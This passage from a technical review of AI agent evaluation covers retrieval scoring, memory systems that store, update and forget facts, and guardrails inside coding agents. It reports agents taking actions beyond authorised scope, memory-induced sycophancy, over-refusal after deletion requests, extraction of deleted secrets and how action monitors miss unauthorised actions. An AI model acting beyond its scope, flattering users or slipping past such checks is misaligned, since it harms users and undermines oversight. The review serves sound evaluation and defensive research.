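| AgentIR-4B | 78.9% | 66.3% |

Accuracy rises with recall in every row, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlations for the other two agents, gpt-oss-120B and GLM-4.7, are 0.97 and 0.95. But accuracy can differ even when recall is similar. Agentic-R found barely more of the evidence than BM25, yet the agent's accuracy was 11 points higher with it. One possible reason is that recall weights every evidence document equally, although only some of them contain the answer.

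Recall is a much poorer guide when the models differ. In the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, each search ranked up to 1,000 documents but initially showed the model only five excerpts. The model could then page through the ranking or open a document. The log recorded how much of the evidence reached each stage.

| Model | Evidence returned by the search | Evidence shown to the model | Evidence opened or cited | Correct answers |
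|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 43.3% | 30.4% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 70.3% | 51.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 83.1% |

The search results for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 contained almost the same share of the evidence, but the models' accuracy differed by 28 points. Opus 4.7 was shown less evidence than Haiku and still answered more questions correctly. Returning more documents does not close these gaps. With GPT-5.4, raising the number of documents returned from 5 to 1,000 increased the share of evidence returned from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share shown to the model never exceeded 74.7%. A recall score should therefore count only passages that were shown to the model.

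High recall is not always necessary either. *CORE* (2026) reports that on a version of BrowseComp-Plus, recall was much lower than accuracy for every agent program tested. Several documents may support the same fact, and an agent needs only one of them.

A retrieval score measured outside the agent is easier to obtain but predicts the agent's results less well. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 search set-ups on their own, then connected each to four systems that write reports with Llama 70B. Human assessors had listed the facts that a complete report on each of 19 topics should contain. The table shows how closely the search results' coverage of these facts tracked the reports' coverage, using three measures of search coverage.

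| How the system searches | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Once, with the original request | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Three queries | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| Ten queries | 0.33 to 0.46 |
| Repeatedly, looking for gaps after each round | 0.14 to 0.29 |

The researchers suggest that repeated searching can make up for a weak search program. In the system that searched repeatedly, reports covered 49.0% of the facts with plain keyword search. They covered the same share with a combination of three search methods and a program to reorder the results, which had scored far better than keyword search when the search step was tested alone. But the correlation of 0.29 comes from only 15 set-ups, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. On a second set of simpler questions, the ten-query system had the highest correlations of all (0.84 to 0.89), so issuing more queries does not always weaken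 the link between search quality and report quality.

BrowseComp-Plus shows why scoring the search step separately can mislead. When Chen and colleagues submitted each complete question as a single query, the first five keyword results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found 61.7% of them when it wrote its own queries for the same search program. The separate test correctly ranked embedding search above keyword search, but it did not indicate how well an agent could do with either.

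The choice of score also matters. If five retrieved passages are all relevant but state only the 30-day limit, precision is perfect, yet the refund agent gets just one fact. Samuel and colleagues found that, for individual report topics, the relevance of the search results had almost no correlation with the completeness of the report (−0.02 to 0.14). A score that counted the distinct facts covered, and gave less credit for repeating them, correlated more strongly with completeness (0.26 to 0.56).

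### Irrelevant, contradictory and outdated passages

Precision counts all irrelevant passages equally, but some do far more harm than others. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measures how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving the model the question and only that passage, with an instruction to abstain if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. For the headphones question, a page on gift cards would probably score near zero, while a page on another shop's return period might score near one.

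Models then received one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, which were either weak distractors (an effect below 0.2) or strong ones (above 0.8). Precision and recall are the same in both conditions.

| Model | Correct, weak distractors | Correct, strong distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% |
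| Gemma 3 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% |

Strong distractors lower scores by 5 to 9 points. Better search programs may make this worse, because the irrelevant passages they return resemble the question more closely. Trappolini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues that found this.

Their proposed remedy is a score that subtracts the harm. Each passage i gets a value uᵢ, which is the probability that the model answers when given that passage alone, with a minus sign if the passage is irrelevant. For k passages,

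score = σ( (1/k) Σ uᵢ⁺ + (γ/k) Σ uᵢ⁻ ),

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the positive and negative values, γ is about 1/3, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This score tracked the correctness of answers better than the usual ones. When the researchers used the passage values to choose the best five of 25 passages, Llama 70B's wrong answers fell to 3.0%, compared with 9.5% when they chose by relevance alone. The choice relied on knowing which passages were relevant, so it shows the possible gain, not what a working system would achieve. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. All six models are small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may be harder to distract.

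Unlike distractors, contradictory passages each seem to answer the question. If the search returns both the 30-day and the 60-day page, the results are insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition unless something in them shows which page applies. A date on each page would be enough, so the search program should keep the dates when it cuts pages into passages.

An outdated passage is harder to detect when it is the only one retrieved. Rashtchian and Juan mention a question about how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer is nine, since the country added sesame in 2023. A page saved the year before would give eight, with nothing to indicate a problem. When Joren and colleagues examined answers marked wrong despite sufficient context, they found real cases of this kind, in which the source gave a different answer from the answer key.

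A team can measure both effects on its own documents by asking the same questions with only the current page, only the old page, and both pages in each order. The results with both pages show which one the model prefers and whether the order matters. The team can also repeat the test with a sentence telling the agent to follow the most recent page. A similar sentence made programming agents abandon outdated project instructions in Xu and Wu's experiments, although models may treat retrieved documents differently from instructions.

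### Long contexts that contain the right passage

Early work on long contexts focused on where information appears in the prompt. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that models tended to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. Trappolini and colleagues reproduced the pattern with Qwen2.5 7B by moving one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones, but adding a separate weight for each position to their score hardly improved how well it predicted answers. They also cite a 2025 study that found position had little effect with real search results. The order of the passages is therefore a minor concern for current agents.

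Length deserves more attention, because Du, Tian and colleagues found that it lowers performance even when the model has the right passage. The size of the loss depends on the task. In the BrowseComp-Plus test without a search step, GPT-4.1 received all the evidence for each question at once and answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. The evidence for each question would be about 32,000 words if the documents were of average length for the collection. All of that text was relevant, which makes the test easier than a typical long search. Length can also be a hard limit for a model with a smaller context window. For 50 of the 830 questions, the evidence did not fit into Qwen3-32B's window.

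A search tool that returns only the first 512 tokens of each document can find the right document and still leave out the answer. In 13.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, the answer does not appear that early in any document known to contain it. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open complete documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. A tester who records only whether the search found the right document would miss this fault, but would catch it by checking whether the returned text is sufficient to answer the question.

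Adding more text to the context stops helping once the text contains no new facts. Joren and colleagues found that extending the context from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient context, but extending it to 10,000 added almost nothing. A team could run the same check on its own questions and set the limit at the length where this share levels off.

### When the agent writes its own queries

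A simple system searches once, with the user's question, while an agent bases each new query on the results it already has. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, lists this as one of their defining properties.

A bad result therefore wastes space and can also mislead later searches. If the refund agent's first search returns last year's page with its 60-day limit, the next query may be "exceptions to the 60-day return period", which matches other old pages better than current ones. Each further result then seems to confirm the first, and the last search might get an excellent score on its own because its results match the query.

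AgentIR directly tests how earlier results affect later searches. Chen and colleagues trained versions of their search program that received different parts of the agent's history along with the query. With the version that received the agent's earlier queries and reasoning, the three agents answered 63.1%, 64.3% and 60.8% of the questions correctly. Adding the retrieved documents lowered this to 60.0%, 58.7% and 58.7%. The researchers attribute the loss to irrelevant documents misdirecting later searches, but the documents also left room for only about the last three steps of the history.

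With the documents included, 11.5% of Tongyi-DeepResearch's runs found no evidence documents. Those runs averaged 37 searches, versus 27 for all runs. This fits the idea that errors compound, but hard questions would also produce long, fruitless searches.

The best version combined the current query with only the agent's latest reasoning, and reached 66.3%, 67.0% and 64.7%. The latest reasoning usually includes what the agent has confirmed but not the guesses it has abandoned, so it carries forward fewer mistakes than the full history.

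Models also differ in how readily they abandon a wrong guess. Hsu and colleagues compared runs in which GPT-5.5 succeeded and Claude Opus 4.7 failed. When a candidate answer did not fit, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the original clues, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same candidate. The limit of 300 seconds per question may also have contributed to Opus 4.7's failures, since it made 6.8 searches per question, compared with 13.5 for GPT-5.5. The researchers tried a longer limit only with GPT-5.4, whose accuracy rose by one point.

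Some agents recover from a bad first result and others keep following it, so an average over all searches is a poor measure of either. A trace is more useful if it lists the query, the passages shown to the model and the documents it opened at each step. The tester can then replace the first bad result with the correct passage and let the agent continue. If the refund agent still goes back to the 60-day limit, the fault is in how the model uses what it finds.

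## Memory: tests of writing, updating and recall, and experiments over long runs

A person wrote the shop's returns page and can correct it, but an agent's memories are written by a program. The program, which usually relies on a language model, reads past conversations and selects what to keep, so the refund agent's notes can be wrong before any search begins. A test of memory therefore has to cover how the program writes and revises its notes as well as how it finds them.

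### Four steps from a conversation to an answer

A memory system first extracts facts from a conversation and stores them as short notes. When a later conversation makes a note outdated, the system should update it. For each new request it retrieves the notes that seem relevant, and the model answers with those notes in its context. For a history of conversations D and a question q,

answer = A(R(U(E(D)), q), q),

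where E, U, R and A stand for extraction, updating, retrieval and answering.

Suppose a customer gives an address in Leeds and later says she has moved to York, but the refund agent sends her return label to Leeds. The system may have failed to store the move, or stored it but kept the old address as current. The search may have returned only the old note, or the model may have received both notes and used the wrong one. All four faults produce the same label, so testers need a reference answer for each step to find the one that failed.

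*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether memory systems store, update and recall facts correctly. The researchers generated life histories for 20 simulated users, whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, and turned them into conversations with an assistant. The medium-length version has 30,073 turns, 14,948 facts and 3,467 questions. For each session, the researchers list the facts to store and the old facts to replace, and they supply an answer to every question. Annotators checked about half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct. The benchmark doesn't score retrieval separately, so a failed search shows up as a missed update or a wrong answer.

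After each session, GPT-4o compared what the system had stored with the references. The main measures are:

- Extraction recall: the share of reference facts that the system stored correctly.
- Extraction accuracy: the average correctness of everything the system stored.
- False-memory resistance: the share of distractors that the system did not store. A distractor is a false statement that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. The benchmark has 2,648 of them.
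- Update omission: the share of required updates that the system failed to make.

| System | Extraction recall | Extraction accuracy | False-memory resistance | Correct updates | Omitted updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
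| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

Zep has no extraction scores because its interface cannot list the notes from a given session.

Mem0, which stores conversations as short factual notes, kept 42.9% of the facts it should have kept. It made 25.5% of the required updates correctly, omitted 74.0% and got 0.45% wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the omissions to extraction, because Mem0 cannot update a note it never wrote.

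Yet Mem0 answered 53.0% of the questions correctly, more than either earlier figure would suggest. One reason is that it tends to keep the important facts, and its recall is 65.0% when facts are weighted by importance. Another is that only 180 of the 3,467 questions (5%) test whether the system has kept track of a change. A further 828 (24%) ask about something the user never mentioned, so a system with an empty memory could get them all right by answering that it doesn't know. This mix of questions also helps to explain why Zep's share of updates made was 31 points higher than Supermemory's, but its share of correct answers was only one point higher.

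### How an empty memory resists false ones

Memobase has the best false-memory resistance in the table, but it stored only 14.6% of the true facts. A system that stored a random share r of all the claims it encountered, true or false, would have a recall of r and a resistance of 1 − r, so a system that stored nothing would have perfect resistance.

Comparing the share of true facts stored with the share of distractors stored (100% minus the resistance) is more informative. Mem0 stored the two at nearly the same rate, 42.9% of the true facts and 43.2% of the distractors. Supermemory stored 41.5% and 48.2%, and Memobase 14.6% and 19.2%. Only MemOS stored a larger share of the true facts than of the distractors, at 74.1% and 55.1%. The comparison is rough, because the distractors resemble real memories and some of the true facts are minor details that a good system might skip.

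For the long version of the benchmark, the researchers inserted unrelated exchanges, such as mathematics questions, until each user's history reached about a million tokens. Mem0's recall fell to 3.2% and its share of correct answers to 28.1%, while its false-memory resistance rose from 56.8% to 87.7%. MemOS's recall rose to 81.9%, but its resistance fell to 28.9%.

Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS. MemOS's lead in recall and updating is too large to come from small choices in scoring, but the ranking needs independent confirmation because the people who designed the test also built the top-ranked system.

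### Changing one module at a time

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) compared 12 memory systems, several of them newer than those in HaluMem, with two baselines: a model that reads the whole history and a plain embedding search. Two of the researchers also work at MemTensor, so the study is not fully independent of HaluMem. Even so, MemOS did not score highest on the test of updating, which used questions from the LongMemEval benchmark about facts that had changed. Zep's answers contained the correct wording 44.4% of the time, compared with 37.8% for Cognee, 28.9% for MemOS, 20.0% for the model that read the whole history and 15.6% for Mem0. All the scores in this test are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that it had only 45 questions and that Zep beat Cognee by three of them. The larger gap between Zep and Mem0 is less likely to be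 due to chance.

No system was best at everything. In a set of database tasks, the model given the whole history produced the exact expected output most often (48.2%), while MemoChat completed the most tasks (55.4%).

The experiments on single modules are more useful to developers than the rankings. In these experiments, researchers changed one part of a system and left the rest alone. The LoCoMo scores below measure word overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers about long conversations. The LongMemEval scores give the share of answers that contain the correct wording.

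| Module | System and change | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | LightMem: user's own words → summaries | 38.9 → 15.6 | 26.0 → 11.7 |
| Storage | LightMem: user's own words → compressed text | 38.9 → 38.6 | 26.0 → 10.7 |
| Storage | MemTree: shallow tree → deeper tree | 30.7 → 31.2 | 23.0 → 23.3 |
| Extraction | MemOS: fast → fine-grained | 40.8 → 5.0 | 20.7 → 22.3 |
| Retrieval | SimpleMem: direct search → planned search | 18.7 → 20.7 | 17.0 → 21.7 |
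| Maintenance | MemoryOS: immediate → delayed consolidation | 23.2 → 20.6 | – |

Replacing the user's words with summaries lowered scores far more than any reorganisation raised them. A deeper tree cannot recover a date that the summary left out. MemOS's drop to 5.0 is so steep, and so inconsistent with its small gain on LongMemEval, that it may reflect a malfunction rather than real harm from careful extraction. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the settings differ from those of the main comparison.

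Short tests overstate how well some systems perform. Plain embedding search scored 37.1 on LoCoMo when the evidence was recent and 7.4 when it was many sessions old. Cognee and Zep had the highest overall scores but needed 117 and 155 seconds of processing per question, including the time to build the memory, while MemoryOS scored nearly as high with 29 seconds. These results may stay valid longer than most in this field, because the ranking of six set-ups changed little when Zhou and colleagues tried four different models, including GPT-5.4.

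### Conflicts that nobody announces

Updating an address is easy when a customer says "my address has changed", but harder when she says only that she likes her new flat in York and doesn't mention the old address. *STALE* (2026) tests such cases with 400 expert-checked scenarios, each with three questions. For the shop's agent, the tester would ask whether the Leeds address is still current, then ask the agent to send a label "to my place in Leeds as usual" and see whether it objects, and finally request a label without naming a city. An agent might answer the first question correctly and still print the wrong label.

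*MemConflict* (2026) also checks which memories the system used, so a tester can tell whether a correct answer came from the right memories or from luck. Its conversations are simulated and probably tidier than real ones. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) tests disagreements between sources rather than between older and newer information. The shop would face this if the courier's record showed a delivery but the customer denied receiving it. Trusting the newest note would then be a poor rule, so the benchmark also tests whether a system abstains when it should.

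### True details in the wrong conversation

An accurate memory can still do harm when it is applied to the wrong case, as happened with the lost-parcel refunds. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve personal details even when they are entirely irrelevant, and that models then give those details too much weight.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, study two forms of over-personalization. In cross-domain leakage, memories from one part of a user's life affect answers about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief makes the model more likely to agree with the user than to answer truthfully. Across seven models, supplying the memories grouped by domain instead of in one long list reduced leakage by 8.8% on average. The gain is modest, but the method requires no change to the model or the memories.

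Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, had the model reason about whether a stored preference applies before using it. This fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a commercial assistant. Because these cases were all failures, they cannot show how many good answers the method would spoil, for instance by ignoring a relevant preference.

A team can measure the effect of an irrelevant note in an agent's memory with a substitution test, which runs the same task with and without the note. For example, a note that the customer is a nurse should not affect a refund.

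### Agents that imitate their own past runs

Some agents remember whole tasks instead of facts about a user. Each record pairs a task with what the agent did, and when a new task arrives, the agent receives the most similar records as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested four policies for saving these records, using three agents that ran on GPT-4o mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies network attacks.

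| What the agent saves | EHRAgent, correct | AgentDriver, successful | CIC-IoT Agent, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that an LLM approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

EHRAgent started with 100 records and worked through 2,392 tasks. It performed worse when it saved every run than when it saved none, while strict selection more than doubled its accuracy. Strict selection uses the correct answers, which a working agent does not have, so the last row shows what a perfect check could achieve. Approval by an LLM is closer to practice, and it helped EHRAgent a great deal, although the check was only the agent's own signal that the task was complete. LLM approval helped CIC-IoT Agent little, and AgentDriver did slightly worse with it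 than with a fixed memory.

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps when the stored run was right, but a wrong run leads to what they call error propagation. If the refund agent once wrongly paid out for worn shoes and saved the run, it will probably refund the next customer with worn shoes and save that run too.

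Part of their evidence for experience-following is a correlation between running averages, which could rise together just because the memory grows. Two experiments with AgentDriver are more convincing. When the researchers replaced the actions in the retrieved records with correct ones, performance improved immediately, and the improvement grew over time for agents that saved every run or used an LLM to decide which runs to save. When they added errors to the initial records, performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

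Deleting records that had served as examples several times with poor results raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% when the results were judged against the correct answers. Deleting rarely used records as well gave 42.9%, with 248 records instead of 1,012. When an LLM judged the results, deleting poor performers lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the LLM rated useful examples as poor. A team should therefore measure how often its judge is right before using its verdicts to delete records.

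GPT-4o mini is an old model. Some of the AgentDriver results also held with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but those are old too, and a stronger model may copy bad examples less often.

### Errors that return through newly written rules

Many agents also derive general rules from their runs and store them. A rule such as "this customer gets full refunds" is shorter than a full record and easier to reuse, but it may omit the condition that made it correct. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule could return after it is deleted, which they call error reproduction. The agent acts on the rule, and the record of that run enters memory. After the rule is deleted, a model that derives rules from the stored records writes the same one again.

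As a remedy, the researchers propose temporary guidance. The agent stores only its trajectories, the records of its runs and their outcomes. For each new task, it either reads similar records directly or writes guidance from them, depending on what worked before, and then discards the guidance. The researchers compared this design with agents that used stored trajectories, stored rules, or both. They tested three open models on text versions of household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent had ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested the agent on new tasks three times.

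| Model and benchmark | Stored trajectories | Stored rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
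| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Temporary guidance scored lower than another method in two tests, both with Gemma. On ScienceWorld, storing both trajectories and rules scored 56.3%, against 54.1% for temporary guidance. On ALFWorld, an older method called Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on its own failures, scored 98.0% against 97.3%. Both margins are within the variation between repetitions. The paper's title also needs a qualification, because memory helped on the whole, and an agent with no memory averaged only 40.6%. The harm came from adding stored rules to stored trajectories, which lowered the average by four points.

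The table does not show why the stored rules hurt, because the proposed design also differs from the others in learning when guidance is worth writing. A narrower test used guidance throughout and varied only whether the agent stored it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 28.0 and 12.3 points with Llama and by 3.3 and 6.7 with Qwen, so storing the guidance did cause harm in these tests.

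The evidence that errors in memory lead to further errors is much weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged each rule whose use coincided with lower success. In most of six settings, rules derived from runs in which the agent had seen a flagged rule were themselves flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 points. But difficult tasks alone could produce this pattern. If the agent retrieves a rule mainly for hard tasks, that rule will look harmful, and so will the rules the agent derives from those tasks. The researchers present the result only as an association.

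Deliberately wrong rules also did little damage at first. On 30 tasks in simulated phone and web apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23.0% of the time without rules, 40.0% with correct rules and 20.0% with wrong ones. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is about one task. Checking rules before storing them may help. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules, the success rate of the WebShop agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers permanently added screened rules to the temporary-guidance design, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, which suggests that even screened rules can reduce success.

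### Forgetting on request

Deletion has a similar difficulty when a customer asks the agent to forget something private, because other notes may depend on the one she wants gone. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested this with 135 requests in 50 long simulated dialogues. Each dialogue has a twin in which small talk replaces the request. A system earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the twin, so a system that never stored the fact gains nothing. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna:

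| System | Remembered, no request | Forgot on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted attempts at extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Plain search | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
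| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

Most of these systems cannot act on a request to delete information. Plain search, for example, stores "please forget my address" as one more message. LangMem does delete facts, but it also removed some that nobody had asked it to remove, including a street address. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent that had the whole history in its context often refused unrelated questions as well after a deletion request.

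A request passes only if the system answers every question about it correctly, withstands five kinds of attempt to extract the fact, and still recalls three unrelated facts. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The systems also did badly on the individual checks, so the strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low pass rates. Replacing a fact worked better than removing it. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, though the extraction attempts usually still brought out the old one.

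Deleting the right message can still leave its contents in a summary. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, a secret code, added a summary to its memory, and deleted the original record. A single direct question then recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, and never from matched agents that had not received it. This leak is unsurprising because the summary copied the records word for word. When the researchers also deleted every summary that drew on the record and rebuilt them from what remained, they recovered nothing. This fix requires a system that records the sources of each note.

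Even that is not enough if other messages imply the secret. In a conversation reproduced in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), the assistant's later replies reveal the user's location after the user's messages about it are gone. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets that a reader can also work out from ordinary messages. For example, a contract may name a firm, a filing may name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking may name the owner's spouse. They deleted the message that stated each secret, along with everything derived from it. They then tested whether the secret could be recovered, first by asking the assistant, which had to search its own memory, and separately by giving the same model all the surviving evidence.

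In the simplest of five memory designs, which stores each message separately, the assistant could still answer 57% to 60% of the questions after the deletion, down from 91% to 95% before it. When given the evidence, the model answered 96% to 99%. Across all five designs, accuracy before the deletion was 85% to 99%. It fell to between 39% and 76% when an LLM chose ten more messages to delete, although removing five or fewer well-chosen messages would have protected any of the secrets. The main obstacle was the search for messages to delete, which often missed relevant ones because they shared no wording with the request.

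Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to be deducible, so these percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary deletion fails. But they show that questioning the agent is not enough to test deletion. A tester who knows which messages are relevant to the deleted fact should also give the ones that remain directly to a model and check whether it can deduce the fact.

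## Guardrails: detection rates, false alarms and tests inside a running agent

A component test can score a guardrail's verdicts, but it does not show what the agent does after it is blocked. The agent may give up or find another way to do the task, so the tester also has to run the agent with and without the guardrail.

### What a check can see

A check can sit at four points in the agent's loop, and its position limits what it can catch. For the refund agent:

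| Position | What the check reads | What it can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message | An abusive or irrelevant request | Nobody has looked up the order yet |
| Proposed tool call | The tool, its arguments, and any history or records the developer supplies | A refund above the limit, before money moves | It misses whatever the developer leaves out |
| Tool result | The returned text, before the model reads it | Another customer's data, or planted instructions | It cannot know how the agent will use the text |
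| Output | The draft reply | A reply that reveals internal flags | The refund may already have gone out |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed system with checks at two of these points. One scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The other decides whether to allow proposed actions, in place of a human approver. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without running the second check. For other actions, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent's arguments can't influence the decision, and the results because they may contain hostile text. As a result, if the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the check can't determine whether that name came from a tool result or the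 agent made it up.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Three numbers describe a guardrail's accuracy:

detection rate = harmful actions blocked / all harmful actions

false-alarm rate = safe actions blocked / all safe actions

precision = harmful actions blocked / all actions blocked

The miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate. Precision also depends on how common harmful actions are. If a share p of all actions is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

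precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If 1% of 10,000 actions are harmful, a guardrail that blocks 95% of the harmful actions and 2% of the safe ones will block 95 harmful actions and 198 safe ones. Only 95 of its 293 blocks are correct, a precision of 32%. On a test set in which half the actions were harmful, the same guardrail would have a precision of 98%. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in everyday use, where harmful actions are much rarer.

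False alarms also add up over a long task. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 50 safe, independent steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Real errors are rarely independent, because a guardrail that misclassifies one kind of command will block it every time. This concentrates the wrongful blocks in fewer tasks.

Anthropic tested its action check on 10,000 real tool calls by employees and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A fast first stage, with instructions to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of the safe calls. A slower second stage, which rechecks only the flagged calls, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 such actions in the test, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

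At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a 50-step task has an 18% chance of a wrongful block. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, only about 17% of the blocks would be correct. Anthropic tells the agent why the check blocked an action and lets it try something else, so a wrongful block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

People make poor guardrails too, at least when they have to approve many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the gap may be smaller in practice.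 Their rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The shop's rule that a person must approve refunds above $100 could fail in the same way if one employee approves dozens a day.

### Vague, incomplete and outdated policies

The instructions that define what a guardrail blocks can be as faulty as any others. In Claude Code, users can edit the instructions for what counts as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. By default the guardrail trusts only the current code repository, so it may block ordinary uploads to a company's own storage if the company hasn't listed that storage as trusted.

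In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of incomplete rules. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded every action that each product's checker judged. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result.

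Counting these misses against the checkers is a little unfair. The more useful experiment added the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 5) | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
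| Qwen Code (Qwen 3.7 Max) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a checker stricter or more lenient normally reduces one but increases the other. Stating the scope also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Because the added statements came from the answer key, these results show what a complete policy could achieve. A team writing its own policy will leave some gaps.

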